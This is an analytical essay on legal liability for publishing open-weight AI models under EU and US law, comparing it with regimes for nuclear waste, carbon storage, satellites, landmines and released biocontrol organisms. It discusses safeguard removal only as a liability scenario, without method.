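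GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out earlier, so the 1985 law probably still governs claims about them. It is unclear how far that law treats software as a product. However, a substantially modified version counts as a new product, so a derivative that a company starts selling in January could fall under the new rules even if the original model does not.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly covers software. Its preamble lists AI systems as an example and treats their developers as manufacturers. It excludes information, including the content of e-books and "the mere source code of software", and does not mention weights. A developer could argue that weights are only a file of numbers until someone builds a program around them. That argument is weaker once a business puts the weights into a product, because the directive also covers components,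 which can be intangible.

The directive exempts free and open-source software when its makers develop or supply it non-commercially. According to Interoperable Europe, an EU website that compares legal definitions of open source, the directive refers to openly shared source code, whereas the AI Act refers to published weights. Read literally, the exclusion would not cover weights published without their code. But the directive applies only to commercial supply, so a university that publishes weights with no business purpose is outside it either way. Charging nothing does not by itself exempt a company, because commercial supply can be free of charge.

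Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. If an attacker used an open model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could not claim its losses. The directive would therefore leave much of the damage from cyberattacks, one of the main worries about open models, uncompensated.

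### A scalded customer

Suppose a company publishes a language model for free and does no business connected with it. A start-up fine-tunes the model to operate home boilers and sells the system by subscription. The system then overheats the water, which scalds a customer.

The start-up is the manufacturer because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. It is liable even if the fault was already in the weights, since a manufacturer is responsible for the components it builds in. Under the preamble, which covers almost exactly this situation, a business that integrates non-commercial free software can be liable for the software's defects, but the original maker is not. The start-up may have to bear the whole loss. Cooley warns that companies running open-weight models themselves may have no promise from the developer to cover such losses (an indemnity).

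The customer has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them, but the court can order the start-up to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, which the start-up can try to rebut. A disclaimer in the contract does not affect her claim. Her position would be weaker if the system had only recommended a temperature, because the start-up could argue that the fault lay in the information provided.

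### If the developer earns money from the model

It is unsettled whether a free download of model weights counts as commercial when the company that published them also sells hosted access to the same model. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, the European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act counts paid editions and services that make money through the software as commercial activity. That is a separate law with a similar exemption, and heise online's *Software providers beware* describes the scope of both exemptions as disputed. Still, a developer such as Zhipu or Moonshot, which publishes weights and sells access to the same models, would struggle to argue that publishing them is unconnected with its business.

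If the release was commercial, the customer can sue the developer as the maker of a defective component. She can claim the full amount from either company, but to claim from the developer she has to show that the weights were defective. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it published the weights, for instance if the start-up's fine-tuning trained the model to ignore temperature limits. It can also argue that the product's design was at fault, since a boiler should have a temperature limit that no language model can override.

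The first of these defences fails if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that was within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, or if it authorises or consents to a modification, but neither test fits open weights well.

An open-weight developer can supply updates but not install them, and the preamble rules out liability where an owner fails to install one. A developer that published a correction is therefore fairly safe from claims over harm caused by copies whose owners did not install it. The developer is more exposed if it knew of a dangerous flaw and could have published a correction but did not.

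The test of consent could extend a developer's liability much further. GLM-5.2's MIT licence expressly allows anyone to modify the model, so on a literal reading Zhipu has authorised every modification and could be liable for defects that strangers add. Under the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of another component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it, but an open licence expressly grants permission. Even so, a court could reasonably decide that such a general permission does not give the developer control over the people who modify the model. Otherwise, the developer could be liable for defects in thousands of derivatives it had never seen.

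### If an anonymous modifier removed the safeguard

Suppose instead that the original model refused commands that would overheat the water. An anonymous user removed the refusals and uploaded the altered copy, and the start-up built its system on that copy. The start-up is still liable, because it chose the component. The anonymous user would count as a manufacturer only if they substantially modified the model outside the original developer's control and supplied it commercially. A hobbyist would probably not meet that test, and the customer can't sue the user without identifying them.

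Her claim against a commercial developer would depend on whether the original model was already defective because its safeguard was so easy to remove. If it was, the modifier's act would not reduce the developer's liability. The preamble applies the same principle to a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product. The legal test is the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Removing safeguards is so common that a developer could hardly claim to be surprised by it, but tamper-proof refusals are not yet available. A court might conclude that the public isn't entitled to expect them, or that nobody should publish a model whose safety depends on refusals.

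The definition of a substantial modification may also let someone who removes a model's refusals of harmful requests avoid taking on the manufacturer's liability. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it meets two conditions. It must change the hazard or increase the risk, and it must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. A careful developer will have tested a version without refusals before release, and so will have foreseen their removal. The removal might then not count as substantial.

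| Version of the case | Start-up | Original developer | Anonymous modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has no business connected with the model | Liable | Not liable under the directive | Not involved |
| The developer publishes the model commercially | Liable | Also liable if the weights were already defective, or possibly if the licence counts as control | Not involved |
| The start-up uses a copy without the safeguard | Liable | As above, depending on whether its release was commercial | Liable only if acting commercially, and hard to find |
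| A criminal uses such a copy to attack a boiler made by someone else | Not involved | As above, but it is harder to show that the model was defective | As above |

In the last version, the victim's best claim may be against the boiler's manufacturer, if poor security let the attacker in. Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, but copies of a model can last much longer.

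### Can publishing be negligent in the United States?

American liability law is mainly state law, and product liability claims fit freely published weights poorly. In an influential 1998 guide for judges, the American Law Institute based liability for a defective design on weighing its risks against its usefulness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that this brought design claims close to negligence. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists open-source release among the situations that product liability may not cover. In his summary on The ALI Adviser, a legal website, he argues that only negligence is broad enough to cover the main ways a developer might cause serious harm, including open-source releases and poor protection of unreleased weights.

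In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the developer owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care and so caused the harm. To decide what care was reasonable, American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, a developer is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of that harm (L). Suppose filtering hazardous material out of the training data would cost $2 million and lower the chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point. The expected benefit is $5 million, so omitting the filter would be negligent. If the precaution is to withhold the weights, B also includes everything that researchers, companies and defenders would lose. A court should therefore find it easier to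 fault a developer for publishing without proper tests or filtering than for publishing at all.

The harm must also have been foreseeable. Developers would struggle to argue that the removal of safeguards was unforeseeable, because OpenAI assumed it would happen when it tested gpt-oss, and the tools for removing them are free. A developer could foresee removal without foreseeing a particular kind of attack, but if a test showed that a model could build working software exploits, such attacks would be foreseeable too.

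A bigger obstacle for victims is that a third party's deliberate crime can count as an intervening cause that ends the earlier party's responsibility. Fertiliser makers were sued over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing on the ground that they could have made their products harder to turn into explosives. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, holding that the makers had no duty to prevent such a use and that the bombers' actions broke the chain of causation. A developer could argue that its model, like the fertiliser, is a useful product that criminals altered.

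However, a crime generally does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. A landlord who ignores broken locks after repeated break-ins can be liable for the next assault. Similarly, a developer might be liable for an attack if it published a model after its own tests showed that the model would greatly help attackers. The fertiliser comparison better fits a general model whose contribution to a crime was small or unexpected.

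Even a careless developer can argue that the attacker would have done the same damage with another model. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and several careless developers could each make it by pointing to the others' models. The victim also has to prove which model the attacker used, which is hard if the attacker ran a private copy.

Giving a model away is not in itself a defence. According to Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, the assumption that open-source developers are immune from liability comes from charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from being sued. Choi accepts that donated code has large public benefits but sees no reason for them to excuse a lack of care. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, likewise rejects the idea that open-source AI is lawful simply because it is open source. *On Regulating Downstream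 AI Developers* (2025) points out that the general duty of care also applies to people who modify a model. A hobbyist whom the EU directive does not cover could therefore still be negligent.

American courts have so far given little guidance on published weights. Ramakrishnan's examples from the first major batch of suits concern chatbots that Character.AI and OpenAI ran themselves, so the outcomes may be a poor guide to a case about a downloaded copy.

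### Bills that would change the rules

The main federal proposal on product liability for AI is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

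The bill would treat people who substantially modify an AI product as developers, according to LegisTrack's *AI LEAD Act*. It would also limit the original developer's strict liability when a deployer has made a major unauthorised change. Open weights raise the same problem here as in the EU, because a licence that permits every change may leave no change unauthorised. A restrictive licence could therefore give a developer more protection than an open one, even if nobody obeyed the restrictions.

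Two more senators signed on to the AI LEAD Act in March 2026, but it has not become law. ModernAction's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as in the Judiciary Committee with no vote scheduled. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law firm's selective list from August, includes only one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. The AI LEAD Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

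The European Commission proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. It might have helped victims who base their claims on fault. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. For now, claims outside the Product Liability Directive depend on each country's own law.

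### Should liability follow control?

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) argues that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Developers control training, testing and release, product builders control what a system can access and do, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it. Buytaert, who founded Drupal, open-source software for building websites, gives the example that the Drupal project is not responsible for a fraudulent website someone builds with its code but is responsible for how it handles a reported security flaw.

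This approach gives the people best able to prevent harm a reason to take care. The start-up in the boiler case was best placed to add a temperature limit, and it would have had less reason to do so if only the model's developer had to pay. Holding the developer liable for everything would also benefit claimants' lawyers more than it would prevent harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that American liability law encourages people to sue whoever has the most money, even if someone else is more to blame.

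The opposing view is that the developer should bear the cost because it made the irreversible decision to publish the model. After publication, the people who control the dangerous copies may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, while the developer is identifiable and had the last chance to stop all the copies at once. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes strict liability for frontier AI in general, by analogy with keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, so it would have to consider that cost before creating a dangerous system.

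Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it takes better account of benefits that go to other people. This matters especially for open weights, because developers earn little from most of the people who use their models. If a developer had to pay for every misuse but received only a small share of the value, it might withhold models that do much more good than harm. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that a developer can always apply stronger safety measures to a closed model. If courts in negligence cases used closed models as the standard of reasonable care, every open release would fail to meet it.

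The two views mainly disagree about harm that remains after a careful decision to publish. Buytaert concedes that publication is effectively irreversible and could be the last moment of meaningful control over a catastrophic model. If responsibility follows control, the developer is responsible for the decision to publish, including the dangers it could foresee. A sensible division would make the developer pay when adequate worst-case testing would have shown that the model was too dangerous to publish, and make product builders pay for unsafe products. Some victims of anonymous attackers would still get nothing. Gomes similarly argues that liability in general gives commercial actors an incentive but does not address non-commercial misuse. Bonds or compensation funds could cover some of these victims' losses.

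### Does giving up control reduce liability?

In the EU, giving up control of a model can reduce a developer's liability for dangers that nobody could have discovered at the time of release. A manufacturer can avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect at any point while the product was under its control. Suppose one company runs a model as a service, another publishes the weights of an identical model, and a year later researchers discover a new kind of flaw in both. The first company still controls its model, so it has to keep up with new knowledge. If publication ended the second company's control, a court would judge that company by what was discoverable on the day of release.

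This advantage is limited because published weights don't change by themselves. A flaw that researchers find in an original copy was usually there from the start, so the developer usually can't claim that it arose later. The developer would have to prove that nobody could have found the flaw at the time, which is difficult if a standard test would have revealed it.

The rules could do more harm by discouraging developers from correcting their models after release. Since the ability to supply updates is a sign of control, a developer that keeps publishing corrections may look more responsible for its model than one that abandons it. The directive reduces this risk by providing that a newer version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. American evidence rules similarly stop claimants from using later repairs to prove negligence. Lawmakers could go further and state that publishing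 a correction does not extend a developer's control over other people's copies.

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in relying on lawsuits, because society depends heavily on developers to discover and disclose the risks of new models. A worst-case test that reveals a dangerous ability could become the best evidence against the company that ran it. Courts can partly correct this by treating a failure to test as negligent. A legal duty to test would be more reliable, and lawmakers could add some protection from lawsuits for developers that pass.

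American negligence law can remove the legal advantage of giving up control. If a developer can't correct or recall a model, any harm may last longer and affect more people, which increases both the probability and the size of the loss that courts weigh against the burden of precautions. A court could therefore expect more testing and stronger precautions before an open release than before a closed one.

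## Which regimes plan for the day when control ends?

Rules on nuclear waste, stored carbon dioxide, satellites and scattered landmines permit hazards even though the party in charge will one day leave. They require preparations that should keep the hazard tolerable once nobody is tending it. Engineers call this passive safety because it depends on how people built or placed a thing, not on anyone acting afterwards. The approach suits published weights in one respect, because a developer also knows in advance when its control will end. It fits less well after release, because copies of a model multiply and strangers can make them more capable.

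### A salt mine that must stay safe for 10,000 years

At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), near Carlsbad, New Mexico, the US Department of Energy buries waste from defence programmes about 655 metres underground in an ancient layer of salt. The waste is mostly clothing, tools, rags and sludge that carry small amounts of plutonium. Salt under pressure flows slowly, so it will eventually close the disposal rooms and encase the waste without pumps, guards or repairs.

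The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the standard that the Department has to meet. EPA's *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Management and Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (1993) limits how much radioactive material may escape in the 10,000 years after disposal. The limits grow with the amount of waste. For every million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of waste like WIPP's, they allow 100 curies of plutonium-239 or 100 curies of americium-241. If several substances escape, the assessor divides each release (Q) by its own limit (L) and adds the results:

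R = Q₁/L₁ + Q₂/L₂ + …

In a repository with three million curies, each of those two limits is 300 curies. If 150 curies of plutonium-239 and 60 of americium-241 escaped, R would be 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The Department must show that R has less than one chance in 10 of exceeding 1, and less than one chance in 1,000 of exceeding 10. The standard requires a "reasonable expectation" of this, because nobody can prove what will happen over such a long period.

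The Department's calculation can count on guards, maintenance and monitoring for at most 100 years. The Department should keep them going for as long as practicable, but the calculation cannot rely on them for the other 9,900 years. Markers, archives and government ownership may count for longer. In guidance attached to the standard, EPA accepts that these can make accidental digging less likely, but not that they can rule it out.

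The main risk at WIPP is that someone will accidentally drill into the waste. In its most recent approval of the site, *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification* (2022), EPA expects no releases if nobody does. A deep borehole is the only route to a significant release. The Department therefore has to estimate how often people will drill there over the next 10,000 years, and it bases the estimate on the past 100 years of drilling in the surrounding oil and gas region, the Delaware Basin.

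That estimate rose from 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years in the 1996 application to 52.5 in the 2004 one, according to the Department of Energy's *Delaware Basin Annual Report* (2005). EPA's original guidance had suggested that no one need assume a rate above 30. Drilling methods also changed. The 1996 application described horizontal drilling as uncommon in the basin, but the Department of Energy's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2024) found horizontal sections in all 29 wells completed near the site in the year to August 2023.

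The Department and EPA have also disagreed about how well future drillers will seal their holes. In its 2019 application, the Department raised the assumed share of abandoned boreholes with a continuous plug from 4% to 40%, which significantly reduced the predicted releases. EPA rejected the reasoning, partly because a borehole through WIPP would probably qualify for a waiver from the plugging rule. When EPA reran the Department's model with the older method, the release with a one-in-ten chance of occurring rose from 0.069 to 0.079, against a limit of 1. EPA also found errors in the chemical data that had understated the solubility of some elements by a factor of about ten. Even with all of EPA's corrections combined, the site stayed within the limits.

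WIPP's calculated margin is wide, and EPA, a separate agency, has tested it with its own assumptions. EPA first certified the site in 1998 and has recertified it four times, according to its *WIPP Certification and Recertification*. These reviews continue until the site closes, and the next application was due by 26 November 2026.

Nobody knows yet how the WIPP nuclear waste repository will perform without an operator, and so far it has needed one. After an accidental release of radioactive material in February 2014, the repository shut for nearly three years. Workers could not enter the contaminated area to maintain its ceilings and walls, so it became unsafe and the Department of Energy abandoned part of it. Closure is also further off than planned. The American Nuclear Society's *EPA approves expanded waste storage at WIPP* (2025) reports that EPA approved two more groups of disposal rooms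 in August 2025. The Department's *Amended Record of Decision* (2026) adds seven more and moves the end of disposal from 2033 to about 2083. The Department need not submit its final plan for warning markers until its last application before closure.

The federal government has committed to keeping ownership of all such waste sites after they close, so the government that created the waste remains responsible for it.

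### Carbon dioxide storage passes to the state

Companies can keep carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere by injecting it into porous rock deep underground. *Directive 2009/31/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) lets a company in the EU run such a store and later hand it to the national authority.

The company prepares for its departure before it injects any gas. It needs approved plans for monitoring the site and dealing with leaks, a provisional plan for the period after closure, and financial security to cover its obligations. While the site operates, the company compares the movement of the gas with its computer model and revises the monitoring plan at least every five years. If gas leaks, the company must take corrective measures and surrender emission allowances, the tradable permits of the EU carbon market.

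Closing the site does not end these duties. The company continues to monitor and repair it until the authority takes over, which Article 18 allows only on four conditions:

- All available evidence indicates that the gas will stay completely and permanently contained.
- At least 20 years have passed, unless the authority is convinced of containment sooner.
- The company has paid a contribution that covers at least the expected cost of 30 years of monitoring.
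- The company has sealed the site and removed the injection equipment.

To meet the condition on containment, the company has to report that the gas has behaved as modelled, that no leak is detectable and that the site is moving towards long-term stability. The European Commission can comment on the authority's draft decision but can't block it.

After the transfer, routine inspections stop and the authority may monitor less closely. It also pays for any later leak. It can recover the money from the former operator only if the operator was at fault, for instance through negligence, poor data or hiding relevant information, so a careful and honest company can leave for good. The public takes on a risk, because the contribution need only cover 30 years of monitoring and the gas has to stay underground permanently.

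Companies have found the terms hard to accept. Weber (2017) describes complaints that some definitions are imprecise and the financial requirements too heavy, which leaves operators unsure how much risk they are taking on. The EU reviewed the directive in 2015 and decided not to amend it. There is little evidence about how the handover works in practice, because the directive is only 17 years old and no site that closed under it can have completed the ordinary 20-year wait.

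### Satellites and the five-year deadline

A satellite operator plans for the end of control before launch. At the end of the mission, it vents leftover fuel and runs down the batteries, because a dead satellite with stored energy can explode years later and scatter fragments across busy orbits. The operator can also move a satellite in low orbit down far enough that atmospheric drag makes it fall and burn up without further commands.

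Guidelines long allowed satellites up to 25 years to fall from orbit after their missions ended. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considered it "no longer sustainable" to leave them up for decades, and its *Second Report and Order* cut the period to five years for satellites under its authority. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) put the rule into effect. It applies to satellites that end their missions in or pass through the region below 2,000 kilometres and that will re-enter the atmosphere uncontrolled. They must come down as soon as practicable, and within five years at most.

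The arrangement depends on the operator still having control of the satellite when it is time to dispose of it. In 2023 the FCC fined the television company DISH $150,000, a small sum for a satellite company, in its first penalty over space debris. DISH had agreed to raise an old satellite about 300 kilometres above its working orbit, but the satellite ran short of fuel and stopped about 122 kilometres above it. In 2020 the FCC had asked for comments on requiring performance bonds, money that operators would put up and lose if disposal failed. It is too early to judge the five-year rule, since no satellite can miss the new deadline before August 2029.

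The 1972 Liability Convention, an international treaty, also makes launching states responsible for damage caused by a satellite, even after it stops responding or its owner goes bankrupt. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. It must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight whether or not it was at fault, but for damage in space only if it was at fault.

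Canada used these rules after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over its northern territory in 1978 and scattered radioactive debris from its reactor. The Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million, about half of what Canada claimed. The case was unusually simple because everybody knew whose satellite it was.

### Mines that have to destroy themselves

Aircraft and artillery can scatter landmines over ground that the army using them does not hold, so there may be nobody to fence the area or warn civilians. *Amended Protocol II*, part of the international Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, therefore requires safeguards in the mines themselves. A remotely delivered anti-personnel mine must have a mechanism that destroys it after a set time and a back-up that makes it inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. A technical annex limits how often these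 mechanisms may fail.

A second mechanism can greatly reduce the number of mines that stay active. If one mine in ten fails to destroy itself and one battery in a hundred lasts longer than it should, only one mine in a thousand stays active, provided the two faults are independent. If a single manufacturing error causes both faults, the number could be much higher. The protocol also bans anti-handling devices (traps that go off when someone tries to move the mine) that can still work after the mine has deactivated itself.

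Armies may place by hand anti-personnel mines that lack these mechanisms, but only inside a marked and protected area that soldiers monitor. They must clear the mines before abandoning the area, unless another state's forces accept responsibility for it. The protocol thus lets armies either keep control or use mines built so that control is unnecessary. Remotely delivered anti-personnel mines must always have the mechanisms.

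According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the government that controls a territory is responsible for clearing mines there. That government can reach the mines, but its country may be the one that was attacked.

Self-destruct mechanisms have sometimes failed. After the 1991 Gulf War, clearance teams in Kuwait found American scatterable mines that had not destroyed themselves, although those mines predated the amended protocol. A mine with a dead battery still contains explosive, so clearance teams have to treat it as dangerous. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct. Most countries have joined it, which suggests that many governments did not consider a low failure rate good enough.

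### What these laws demand before anyone leaves

| Hazard | Required before control ends | What then works unattended | Responsible afterwards | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste at WIPP | Predicted releases within limits for 10,000 years, with active controls counted for 100 at most | Salt closes around the waste | US federal government | Still open, with disposal planned until about 2083 |
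| Carbon dioxide in the EU | Evidence of permanent containment, normally after a 20-year wait | Rock holds the gas | National authority | No site can have completed the ordinary wait |
| US-licensed satellites in low orbit | Disposal plan, drained energy and an orbit low enough to decay | Air resistance brings the satellite down | Launching state, for damage | Five-year deadlines fall in 2029 at the earliest |
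| Remotely delivered anti-personnel mines | Self-destruction and a back-up, within set failure rates | Timers and batteries run out | Government in control of the territory | Some earlier mines failed, and many countries ban them all |

Under each of these laws, the test for a site or device is how dangerous it would be with nobody in charge, however well it was managed beforehand. The laws also set out in advance who will be responsible after the operator leaves.

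The regimes differ in how much proof they require. The rules for WIPP and carbon storage sites require a detailed prediction that an outside authority checks, whereas the satellite rule mainly sets a deadline. The two stricter regimes have had the least chance to fail, because WIPP is still open and carbon storage is at an early stage. They are therefore more useful as examples of how to write such a law than as evidence of whether it works.

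### Would published weights pass the same test?

An equivalent of EPA's 100-year limit on active controls for open weights would set the limit at zero. The developer's safety case could not rely on monitoring, later corrections, takedowns or licence terms, and would have to assume that somebody has removed the model's refusals. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss came close to this. But OpenAI judged its own results, while the Department of Energy has to convince an agency that reruns its calculations and can withhold approval.

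EPA's guidance on nuclear waste disposal lets assessors treat accidental drilling as the worst kind of intrusion and assume that the drillers soon notice their mistake. But people who strip the safeguards from a model do it deliberately and can try as often as they like. A borehole also brings up waste in only one place, while one person can make an altered model available everywhere by uploading it.

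The standard's numerical limits would be hard to copy for the same reason. The Department can estimate future drilling from a century of well records, yet its assumptions began to look dated within 30 years. Open-weight models have only a few years of history, and much of their misuse probably goes unreported. A limit such as one chance in 1,000 of a disaster would be falsely precise. A cap based on worst-case testing would be easier to check.

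Time also reduces the danger from model weights less than it does for other hazards. A retired satellite in low orbit falls, a mine's battery dies, and stored carbon dioxide gradually dissolves in underground water or turns into minerals. Nuclear waste changes more slowly. About three quarters of its plutonium-239 will remain after 10,000 years, so WIPP depends on containment far more than on decay. A stored copy of a model does not decay. Its danger may fall as defenders repair the flaws it could exploit, but unlike the danger from nuclear waste, it may also rise as people find better ways to train the model, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3.

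EPA can set a limit for the whole Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) because the Department of Energy knows how much waste is there, and clearance teams can work from an army's records of where it scattered mines. EPA's standard also requires that removing most of the waste remain possible for a reasonable time after disposal. Open-weight models can't meet a similar requirement because nobody has a list of the copies.

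### Trial periods and successors for models

A staged release, in which the developer first runs the model as a service, is the nearest equivalent to the 20-year wait for carbon storage. A closed carbon store is already in much the same condition as it will be after the handover, so its behaviour is direct evidence of what will follow. A hosted model, by contrast, still has filters, monitoring and a provider that can ban customers, so a staged release can show how ordinary people use the model but not what they would do with an altered copy. To find that out, vetted testers would have to modify the real weights in a secure setting.

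Finding a successor is harder for an open-weight model than for a carbon store. A state can take over a carbon store because its engineers can visit the site, measure the pressure and repair a well. A government that took over responsibility for GLM-5.2 would gain no power over anyone's copy. It could still receive the developer's test results, warn the people most at risk and manage any money the developer had set aside.

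The rule for satellites is a better match because it holds a state responsible whether or not it can still steer the satellite. A treaty could similarly make a government answer to other countries for harm from a dangerous model it let a company publish. This would give the developer's home government, which is best placed to stop a release, a reason to check the model first. But victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, whereas Canada could trace the satellite Cosmos 954 to the Soviet Union. Governments that want their companies to lead in open models would also have little incentive to sign.

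The fault rule for carbon storage might be easier to adopt. A developer that tested thoroughly and disclosed the results could be free of later claims, while one that hid or neglected a danger would stay liable. Developers would also have less reason to avoid looking for dangers. But the victims or the public would then bear the cost of harm from a carefully tested model, as they do for a late leak under the directive.

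The rule for scattered mines is the hardest to meet. An ordinary model file can't expire, because the person who runs it controls the clock and can copy the file beforehand. No safeguard in the weights is yet a dependable substitute. The protocol's alternative for hand-placed mines, a guarded area, corresponds to keeping a model on a service that somebody runs. If lawmakers applied the same choice to AI, developers could freely publish the many models that would do little harm even after hostile modification, but would have to keep dangerous ones under control. The rule would not bind developers in countries that hadn't adopted it.

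## How has the law treated organisms and information that spread once released?

Many countries require a permit before anyone releases a new organism, but their power to stop someone from publishing information is often much weaker. Of 512 species released to control weeds, only four are known to have reduced populations of other plants. Attempts to restrict encryption code and gun files did not stop them from spreading, and governments turned to the companies, products and people that use such information. Organisms and information both keep spreading after whoever released them has lost control, so they are closer precedents for model weights than a buried drum of waste or a dead satellite.

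### A permit for a species that nobody will control

Classical biological control is the release of a foreign species to keep a pest in check permanently. A weed often thrives in a new country because the insects and diseases that attack it at home are missing. Researchers look for one of these natural enemies, test it in quarantine and release it. If it becomes established, it breeds and spreads without further help. Suckling and Sforza (2014) trace both the benefits and the risks to this ability in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*

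The main international standard is ISPM 3, *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (2005), issued under the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty with more than 180 members. Under it, the importer should identify the species, describe its biology, and list the hosts it is known to attack and any danger to other species. The national authority should then assess the risk, before import if possible and before release at the latest. The authority can also have the species reared in quarantine for at least one generation, which helps to reveal parasites and diseases that came with it.

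New Zealand has binding rules. Under the New Zealand Parliament's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996* (1996), as it stood in April 2025, an applicant must describe all the possible adverse effects of a new organism and report how other governments have dealt with it. The country's Environmental Protection Authority must refuse a full release if the organism is likely to do any of the following:

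- significantly displace a native species within its natural habitat
- significantly damage natural habitats
- significantly harm human health and safety
- significantly harm the country's inherent genetic diversity
- cause or carry disease or act as a parasite, unless that is the purpose of the release.

No benefit can outweigh a failure on these points. An organism that passes must also do more good than harm, and the Authority considers how easily people could eradicate it if it formed an unwanted population. The Authority can refuse an application for lack of information, so uncertainty counts against the applicant. An open-weight developer that relies on marginal risk faces no comparable absolute limit.

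### What the applicant still owes after approval

A full approval in New Zealand leaves the applicant with almost no duties. The Authority must grant it without controls, and the person who releases the organism normally only has to report the release within a month. The species then stops being a "new organism" in law, and the Ministry for the Environment explained in an early policy paper that the Act no longer applies to the species. Anyone can breed or move it, although other laws on pests and conservation may still restrict them.

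ISPM 3 similarly gives the importer no duties after release. The authority should prepare contingency plans, keep records that let it trace the organism, and consider emergency action if something goes wrong. It may also monitor the release's effects. The IPPC encourages the authority to warn neighbouring countries before a release that could affect them.

Since 2003, New Zealand has also offered conditional release, which keeps the applicant responsible. The Authority can require monitoring, reporting and contingency plans, and can limit how far the organism spreads and who may use it. Approval normally expires after five years or less, and the organism must then be destroyed or exported unless the Authority has granted another approval. Conditional release suits a crop in a known field much better than a flying insect. Before approving one, the Authority must consider how easily people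 could recover or eradicate the organism.

New Zealand's Parliament offers two routes to approval, which roughly correspond to hosted and open-weight models. An applicant who can keep some control after release accepts continuing duties, while one who will lose control has to satisfy the Authority without relying on such duties.

### Four harmful agents out of 512

Suckling and Sforza searched the scientific literature up to May 2012 for damage to plants that weed-control agents were not meant to attack. They graded each recorded case by its effect on the plant population. The results for the 512 agents were:

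| Worst recorded effect on other plants | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 91.6% |
| Minimal, such as occasional feeding | 33 | 6.4% |
| Minor, with no lasting decline in the population | 6 | 1.2% |
| Moderate to massive, with harm to the population | 4 | 0.8% |

This is a good record for releases that people can rarely reverse. In 77% of the recorded cases, the damaged plant belonged to the same family as the target weed, and all the seriously affected plants were cacti or thistles. Testers can therefore start with the weed's closest relatives, which may be why testing works reasonably well here.

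Some harm may be missing from the review because nobody monitors every wild plant. Suckling and Sforza, who both work for research bodies involved in biological control, think a serious decline would probably have attracted attention. They found much less evidence about indirect effects, such as a second weed replacing the first. Counting agents also gives equal weight to an insect that nibbles one plant and an insect that threatens dozens of species.

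The cactus moth is the most serious failure. It had been celebrated in Australia for clearing prickly pear from vast areas of farmland. In the 1950s, people released it in the Caribbean to control native cacti that they considered weeds. By 1989 it had reached Florida. Suckling and Sforza judge that it may be driving one rare cactus there towards extinction, and they see a high likelihood of attacks on about 87 native cactus species.

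Better laboratory tests alone would not have prevented this, because everyone knew the moth ate prickly pears. The people who approved the release placed little value on those plants, and much of the damage occurred in a country that had no part in the decision. Mexico later eradicated small outbreaks on two islands, which shows that a country can sometimes reverse an invasion if it acts early.

The other major failure involved a European weevil that researchers released against thistles in North America in the late 1960s. They had tested it and found it safe for crops. It then attacked native thistles, which few people valued at the time, and at least one species declined locally. Suckling and Sforza say that neither introduction would be allowed today. Similarly, a worst-case test of an AI model that covers only biology and hacking would miss a danger that nobody had thought to include.

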